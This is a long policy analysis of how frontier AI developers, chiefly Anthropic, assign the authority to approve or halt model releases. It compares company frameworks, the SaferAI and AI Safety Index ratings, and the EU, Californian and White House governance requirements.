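Until that day, the policy contained a stronger promise. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that these levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 2.2 (2025), the last before the rewrite, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic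 harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels".

Under those versions, an RSO who refused to approve a model could cite a rule that the company could not go ahead until its safeguards were ready. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. An RSO can still refuse to approve a model because the benefits don't justify the risks, but this is one executive's judgement against another's, and Amodei can reply that the benefits are larger than the RSO thinks.

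Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if only the careful ones pause, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

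The two commitments to delay that remain are in Appendix A, and both depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
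| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither commitment to delay covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one of those companies is careless. Anthropic would then be free to go ahead, but it would probably justify doing so by pointing to its competitors, and under the policy that argument requires the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. The directors and trustees would therefore make the final decision, rather than the RSO and Amodei.

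"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 met neither test, so Appendix A did not require a delay. A model that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons would not trigger Appendix A unless it also met this standard. The policy provides for stronger safeguards and work with policymakers to address that danger, but it does not commit Anthropic to wait.

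In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second test by clarifying that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. This is a defensible view of runaway progress, but the same definition determines when Anthropic must delay a model, so the clarification also made a mandatory delay less likely.

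Anthropic spelled out in version 3.1 of the RSP that it can pause even when no rule requires it. According to hugobowne's summary, it held Mythos Preview back from general release for reasons outside the RSP. In 2026 it also temporarily stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the tests have resumed.

Critics disagree about how much the old promise was worth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but regards flexibility as its basic design principle. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers thought it was better to be honest about constraints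 than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. They valued the new reports for their transparency, but noted that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A writer at Anthropic, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true, but to ship a model without the promised safeguards, Anthropic would have had to get the board's approval for a weaker rule and publish it. Now Amodei and the RSO can approve the model and give their reasons in a report. The need to weaken the rule publicly gave the RSO some leverage that the job has since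 lost.

### Who holds the post

The policy doesn't name the RSO. When Anthropic published version 2 in October 2024, it announced that Kaplan would take over the job from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Neither the current policy nor Anthropic's page of policy updates confirms that Kaplan still has the job. If he does, the official who must approve new models is also a founder, a senior scientist and a large shareholder.

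Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the amended prospectus, reports that Kaplan held about 242.4 million ordinary shares on 30 September 2026 and Amodei about 245.3 million. A delay that hurt the share price would therefore cost the two men almost the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which considerably reduces their personal stake. But the donation would still shrink if the share price fell, and a founder may care about that too.

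Under the RSP, an external reviewer of a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone there. Anyone who holds Anthropic shares would fail that test, so the RSO is much less financially independent than an external reviewer must be. McCandlish, who holds about 243.4 million shares, would also fail it.

A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. Kaplan has one of seven votes in Founder LLC, the company through which the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, together have two and need two more for a majority. Shareholders don't decide who serves as RSO, so Kaplan's vote doesn't protect his job, but a chief executive has good reason not to antagonize a partner whose vote he may need. The founders are also close, having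 left OpenAI together in 2020, and some had known each other for years before that. A colleague this close may find it easy to raise a concern with Amodei in private but hard to block him in a formal decision that the board will read about.

Access to information is the strongest argument for giving the job to a senior scientist. A chief science officer can see test results the day they arrive and understand them without a briefing, unlike the part-time members of OpenAI's committee. But he may have helped build the model he is judging. An RSO from outside the research organisation, with no shares, would be more independent but less informed. Anthropic could have paired the two, for example by requiring a second signature from a director with no stake in the launch. The RSP has no such requirement outside the exceptional cases that go to the board and the trust.

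### What the trust and the board can do

The board could overrule Amodei and the RSO, and the trust could do so indirectly by choosing directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law doesn't make the directors of a public benefit corporation accountable to the public if they choose profits over the public interest. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability because it chooses directors but has no financial stake in the company.

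A special class of stock, Class T, gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. The trust's appointees already form that majority. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, they became the majority when Vas Narasimhan, of Novartis, was appointed on 14 April 2026. The founders' votes elect the remaining directors.

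NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. To stop a release over his objection, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the board would then have to overrule him. That could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but not in the few days before a launch. Version 3.2 of the RSP, in April 2026, gave the trust some quicker tools. The trust can require an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These help the trustees learn about a problem, but the trustees still have no general power to halt a release.

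The trust's position is also less secure than its majority suggests. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on LessWrong, raised the possibility that the trust agreement left the trustees with no real power. The prospectus partly answers this by describing an actual right to elect directors. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, with votes on limited matters. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on employees, many of whom have a financial interest in the company's success.

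Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and Anthropic's announcement that the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined described him as the newest member. Anthropic says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees with Bernanke's background could recognise a conflict of interest or a badly run process, but they would probably need help to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough, which is the main reason the right to order an outside review is useful to them.

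The RSP doesn't mention the board's safety and risk committee. Risk Reports go to the full board, and the RSO's duties don't include reporting to the committee. A Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, doesn't describe any committee power over releases. Any such power would have to come from the committee's charter or a board resolution. The committee has two members, so under Delaware's default rules it needs both for a quorum and both votes to act. Either member could therefore prevent the committee from halting a release, or from approving one if its sign-off were required.

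The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. So one founder helps oversee the company's governance, another is chief executive, and a third, Kaplan, approves its models if he is still Responsible Scaling Officer.

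### Complaints and outside reviews

Employees are better placed than directors to notice if Anthropic breaks its own policy. They can raise a suspected violation, anonymously or by name, with the RSO or with at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic must investigate promptly and update the board quarterly on all reports, including those it rejects. If it finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026 it published an updated procedure that added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

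If a complaint is about the RSO, at least one board member must receive it. That member need not be independent, so Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, would qualify. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. An employee who believed the chief executive had launched a model without the RSO's approval could go to the RSO, who would know whether it was true. The board would hear about it by the next quarterly update.

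In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged four minor failures to meet the policy's requirements. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the failures posed more than minimal risk. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by loosening the rules, including by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which may well be right. But the RSO both oversees compliance and proposes changes to the policy, so the RSO can recommend a later deadline after the company misses one.

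About once a year, a third party must now assess whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could catch a release that went ahead without the RSO's approval, but wouldn't assess whether the RSO should have approved a release, because the review doesn't cover the substance of decisions. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

The August 2026 Risk Report described a more serious lapse. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used automated filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. For most of that time the old policy was in force, which promised not to deploy models without adequate safeguards. The strict rule did not help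 because the people responsible for enforcing it either did not know the filters were off or did not act on it. The disclosure also counts in favour of the new reports, in which Anthropic must describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the reports' value, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong. He said Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, and he thought the report was moderately good news on balance, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst.

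That proviso is the reason for reviews by outsiders who can see the unpublished text. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined one part of the February 2026 Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's reviewers saw five passages that were missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. They also received answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to indicate where their conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see. However, Anthropic supplied the material, and the review covered only one of the risks.

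The RSP requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic had not declared any of its models highly capable, so inviting METR was its own choice.

Even a mandatory outside review would come too late to affect Amodei and the RSO's decision. The directors normally receive the report only after that decision. Anthropic must send it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so an objection could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report. Anthropic will "try to work toward" finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust conduct theirs, and may later require that order.

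## How other developers assign the decision, and how outside reviewers rate them

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI also publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Such frameworks became common after sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in May 2024. At Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, executives decide whether to release a model. At Google DeepMind, an internal body that the company doesn't identify makes the decision. None of these four companies' frameworks gives a board committee the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's does.

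### Who signs off

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has a fairly clear rule for releases, but it is unclear who makes the decision. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping people with modest resources make a biological or chemical weapon. When a model reaches such a level, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" signs off on the safety case.

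The section on governance structure in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long and describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" without defining them. The decision to delay or halt a release could therefore belong to a committee of safety specialists, one vice-president, or the managers who built the model. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the section as "thin" but the framework as improved overall.

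Whoever makes this decision at Google DeepMind has a lot of discretion. In weighing the risk of misuse, they may consider that a competitor already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, which makes Google's own release look less harmful. Anthropic's board and trust would have to approve if the company relied heavily on that argument, but Google DeepMind has no such step. Google DeepMind also has room to decide when the process applies, because an updated model needs a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

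Microsoft identifies its decision-makers by rank. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and then add safeguards. The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance receive the results and a recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do, which is a sensible duty because they have little other evidence. But the officers "or their delegates" make the final decision, and Microsoft does not require a delegate to come from outside the team that built the model.

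Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, names two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, but describes their powers inconsistently. In one passage, either of them may approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In another, the Director runs the process and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director, so under either reading the Director could not hold back a model that the Chief AI Officer wanted to release. Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in 2025, when he joined Meta to run its AI laboratory. If he still has both jobs, he is responsible for both building Meta's models and approving them.

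Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* leaves the go/no-go decision to "senior leadership" without saying who that is. If a model exceeds a danger threshold, its testers report the result to the development team's senior vice-president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment. Results below the threshold go through the ordinary launch process, so who hears about a result depends largely on whether the testers think the model exceeds the threshold.

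### Who else could stop a launch

The managers responsible for building and selling a model have more to lose from a delay than people outside that product line. Amazon's Chief Security Officer and lawyers are presumably outside it, and they learn of a dangerous result when the senior vice-president does. But Amazon doesn't give them a veto, so they would have to persuade the leaders who make the decision.

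Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit and board oversight, and Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance. Neither arrangement helps much in the week before a launch, because auditors mostly check afterwards whether people followed the procedure, and a board may not meet for months.

Meta also has a mandatory, company-wide risk review, which must show before a new launch that its risks are sufficiently mitigated. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a similar central process, which verifies before a release that staff have addressed its risks. If the reviewers work outside the AI teams and can fail a launch, each review could be its company's strongest check. Neither framework specifies who the reviewers are or whether the executive who approves the model can overrule them.

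Under a reporting procedure that Meta is still developing, every report ultimately goes to the company's internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had ignored Meta's framework could report it anonymously, but the Chief AI Officer would still see the complaint. Anthropic's policy at least requires a complaint about the RSO to reach a member of the board.

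### When safeguards are not good enough

Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but Microsoft still promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, until its safeguards improve. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold until it has appropriate safeguards, but doesn't promise to stop developing it.

Meta softened the wording of its framework in April 2026. The first version's measure was "Stop" for a model at the critical threshold and "Do not release" for one at the high threshold. These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published the next day, described the new framework as "more rigorous".

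Meta's new rules are stricter in some respects. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophic scenario, rather than "uniquely enable" one, so the rules should cover more models. Meta also added loss of control over AI to the dangers it tests for, and committed to publishing a report on each major release. It still can't release a model at the high threshold unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But an employee arguing for a halt can no longer point to the word "Stop" and must instead argue that the safeguards are insufficient, which the Chief AI Officer or the Director decides.

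### Models used inside the company

Google DeepMind requires its governance function to sign off on some internal uses as well as on releases. If a model could substantially speed up AI research or undermine human control, the governance function must accept the remaining risk before any "high-risk" internal deployment. If the danger is that people might misuse the model, for example in a cyberattack, only external deployment needs sign-off, because Google DeepMind says background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. Continued development requires adequate security for the model but not sign-off.

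Meta counts internal use as a type of deployment, so internal use seems to need the Chief AI Officer's approval, although Meta says some requirements don't cover every type. Meta has good reason to include it, because it judges loss of control to be about as likely when only employees use a model as when the public does. Meta will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

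Amazon's framework has a gap around internal use. One of its three thresholds covers models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous AI. Such a model would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside Amazon. The company would have to add safeguards once a model crossed the threshold, but the framework ties leadership's approval to deployment, and its promise to hold a model back applies to public release.

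Microsoft tests its most advanced models during training, before deployment, and at least every six months. This could expose a dangerous ability long before launch, but Microsoft requires no separate approval before employees use the model. Its framework also mainly covers models that Microsoft builds or heavily retrains, so it may add little protection for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells.

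Two other frameworks describe their scope broadly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including during development, so early assessment is allowed but not required. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, put a new framework into effect on 30 June that covers the development, deployment and release of models such as Grok (xAI, 2026). Because it lists development separately, it could cover internal models, but a broad scope doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for approving their use.

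### Seven companies compared

The third column of the table lists only bodies that a company has given a specific role. Any of these companies' boards could also intervene using its ordinary powers. A dash means the point is unresolved, and a rule may still exist.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who outside the product line can stop a release | Coverage of internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
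| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a staff group | The Safety and Security Committee | Partial: safeguards during development at the Critical threshold |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the RSO | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Yes, but with looser reporting rules |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear, because the function is unnamed | High-risk uses, for automated research and loss of control only |
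| Microsoft | Executive Officers or their delegates | None named | Nothing specific |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | None named, unless the company-wide risk review can | Yes, as a type of deployment |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | None named | Release rules concern public deployment |
| xAI | — | — | Development is within the stated scope |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all require approval before they release a dangerous model, which is a stronger default than OpenAI's. But at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, management gives the approval, so an executive who wants a launch can approve it, while the members of OpenAI's committee don't work for the people who want to launch.

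### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

A table like this one records whether a power exists on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) goes further and scores the documents. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and applied them to the frameworks of twelve companies. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which part of its framework is in dispute.

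Governance is one of four areas the reviewers scored, along with identifying, analysing and treating risks. It has six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture, and transparency.

One of the governance criteria is whether the company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it documents a similar position, the RSO, in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each because they mention a related role without describing it fully. The other eight companies scored zero. Across all twelve, the average was 12.5 percent and the median was zero.

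Anthropic's score is based on what its policy contained about the post, which an outsider can check, and not on who held the post or how independent that person was.

Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The median governance score was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 percent for audits and zero for board oversight, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40 percent with equal weighting, but the ceiling would be 80 percent.

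The ceiling for governance was 75 percent, 55 points above the median and the largest gap among the four areas. The ceiling for risk analysis was only 39 percent. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. If so, most companies could do much better on governance without any scientific advance, since another AI company has already written down most of what they lack. Independent checks were especially scarce, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

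The researchers also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They accept that such flexibility may be pragmatic when the science is so uncertain. Google DeepMind and Microsoft defend their own flexibility in similar terms, and both expect to revise their frameworks substantially as they learn more. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to leave a technical threshold open, but a poor reason not to name the body that decides, since a company presumably knows that already.

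Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all changed their frameworks since the study came out, so its scores apply to older versions. Meta, for instance, would probably now score higher on the criterion for a risk executive, because it has named a Director of Alignment and Risk and promised the post sufficient staff, money and computing power. But the Director cannot overrule the Chief AI Officer, so Meta's score could rise without anyone gaining the power to stop a release. The study also criticised companies for weakening commitments without a clear justification or a record of changes. Meta's change log does at least show that the company removed "Stop".

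### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an index that assesses much more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues described it as covering 33 indicators in six domains. The July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), includes recommendations to each company, and several of them concern who decides.

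The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, so that releases would need the group's approval. But the group's members work for the executives they would be blocking, and without protection against dismissal they might soften a recommendation rather than veto the chief executive's launch. The institute also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, a model goes into broad internal use.

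In 2026 the institute credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to internal deployment, but advised it to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. SaferAI had made much the same criticism of the industry in 2025. If Google DeepMind already has a suitable committee, it could answer most of the criticism by publishing the committee's name, membership and powers.

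### Whether anyone would be obeyed

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have documented, that the scoring criteria mostly test whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring requires subjective judgement. An outside reader can confirm that Microsoft has promised to pause, but not whether a Microsoft executive would give up a major launch to keep that promise.

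Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve in December 2025, when its bioweapon filters were still off for some contractors' conversations. The score measured Anthropic's policy, so it was not wrong, but a customer or regulator who took it as a measure of the company's conduct would have been misled.

A rating can also understate real authority. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omits the committee's power to require mitigations, so a reviewer who read only that document would underestimate the committee's authority.

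## What laws and public agreements require of internal decision-makers

A company can rewrite its own framework, so a firmer guarantee that someone inside can stop a release would have to come from a law or an agreement with a government. No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to have such a person or committee. European and Californian rules require developers to describe how they make release decisions and, to different degrees, hold them to that description. The White House obtained an unenforceable promise of board committees. Only OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, which bind no other company, name a committee and recognise its power to halt a release.

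### Europe's code of practice

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of these duties concerns who inside the company decides whether to release a model.

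Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, finished in July 2025, that details the requirements of the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code is not legally binding, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to prove its compliance some other way.

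Measure 4.2 of the chapter sets the strictest default of any of these instruments. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. On paper, this works like a sign-off for training and internal use as well as release. The requirement is probably weaker for a model that never reaches the European market, because the act's duties fall on companies that put models on that market.

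The company sets its own criteria for whether a model's risks are acceptable. It defines tiers of risk, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and explains how it will use them, with a safety margin for errors in testing. It also chooses who applies the criteria. If a head of product who wanted to launch a model had the authority to declare its risks acceptable, the launch could satisfy Measure 4.2 without anyone else's agreement.

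Measure 8.1 deals with who is responsible for what. Signatories must "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and the code then describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
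- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, and "must not also be responsible" for research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process works.

A company may depart from the list if it can show that its own arrangement is suitable. Even a company that follows the whole list doesn't have to give anyone a veto. The committee oversees "processes and measures", and an executive could overrule the chief risk officer before every launch and still comply with the code.

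If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's RSO, he probably could not fill the role described in the third item on the list, because he is also chief science officer. Anthropic may have given that role to someone else or may be relying on a different arrangement, but its own policy does not require the separation of roles.

The code is stronger on records. Before launch, a signatory prepares a report on the model for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also record "key decisions" in its risk management and supply those records on request. An official could ask Anthropic whether its RSO had ever refused a model, or OpenAI which releases its committee had delayed. The public might not learn the answers, because signatories publish only summaries, and only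 where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office receives the model report by launch day, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company has already decided to release the model by then, so officials can use the report to judge that decision afterwards but not to object before customers get the model. The prospect of being judged may still make executives more careful.

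### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it mainly adds disclosure, reporting and transparency obligations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must document the developer's governance structures and cover the risks of using models internally.

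Two of the items the framework must describe bear on who can stop a release. One is the developer's "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry out the framework. The other is how the developer reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither requires the developer to assign the review to a particular person or to give anyone the power to reject a model, so a framework in which the chief executive reviews everything alone would meet both.

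The statute has more force than a pure disclosure rule, however, because a developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and critics have already accused OpenAI of a violation. If a company's framework required a safety officer's approval for every release and the chief executive launched a model over the officer's refusal, the company would have broken state law as well as its own policy.

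Companies have a reason to promise little, because the state can enforce a framework that gives a named officer a veto but can enforce almost nothing in one that refers only to "appropriate governance." A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could drop a veto and announce the change after the launch.

Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the document they write for the law, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has done something similar. Mowshowitz complains that it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with one submission for the law and another "for real". If the compliance framework leaves out the RSO's sign-off, Anthropic could release a model without that sign-off and break only the voluntary policy.

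The legislature seems to have intended this division of labour. The opening findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) declare an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime "foundational but limited".

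SB 53 does more for employees who want to report a problem. A large developer must give them an anonymous channel and share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer the report accuses. Anthropic's policy has no such exception for complaints about the chief executive.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature first passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that made the act similar to California's law, so that it centres on a published framework instead of the ban. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

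The original ban would not have changed who made the decision inside the company. But an employee arguing for a delay could have told the chief executive that the launch was illegal, which is a much stronger argument than saying it was unwise.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. The audits would usually come months after a launch, and an auditor could not fault a company for skipping an approval it had never promised.

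### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

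The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. For the fourth layer, each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will oversee the other three layers, receive their reports, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

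This accord is the only one of these laws and agreements that expects every signatory to have a board committee for AI safety, but it does not give the committee power over releases. Arguably, a committee can't ensure that a company fixes a problem unless it can also delay the release until then, but a chief executive could answer that the company will fix the problem after launch. In the terms used for OpenAI's committee, the accord provides for oversight, and a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

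The quoted text also doesn't define "independent." Most members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also sit on the board of the company that sells the models, while neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee is an employee. Each company decides whether its own committee counts as independent, since the accord has no body that would rule on it.

The accord is not a law, though Trump called it "morally binding". It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the document leaves open turning its measures into law.

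Since then the clearest progress has been on outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November, reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic had promised this before the accord, and OpenAI had pledged to match it, so neither commitment can be credited to the White House. Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies were protecting their intellectual property and had not given evaluators the full access they promised.

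An embedded evaluator who had read the test results could make an internal veto more useful by giving directors or an officer an account that does not come from the people who want to launch. But the evaluators advise and report, and have no authority to stop a release.

### Halts imposed from outside

A government can also give itself the power to stop a model without regulating the company's internal arrangements. The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

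These powers are best suited to a model already on sale, because the AI Office receives the full report on it at that point. They also depend on officials who can understand the report quickly. When the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter presented it in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

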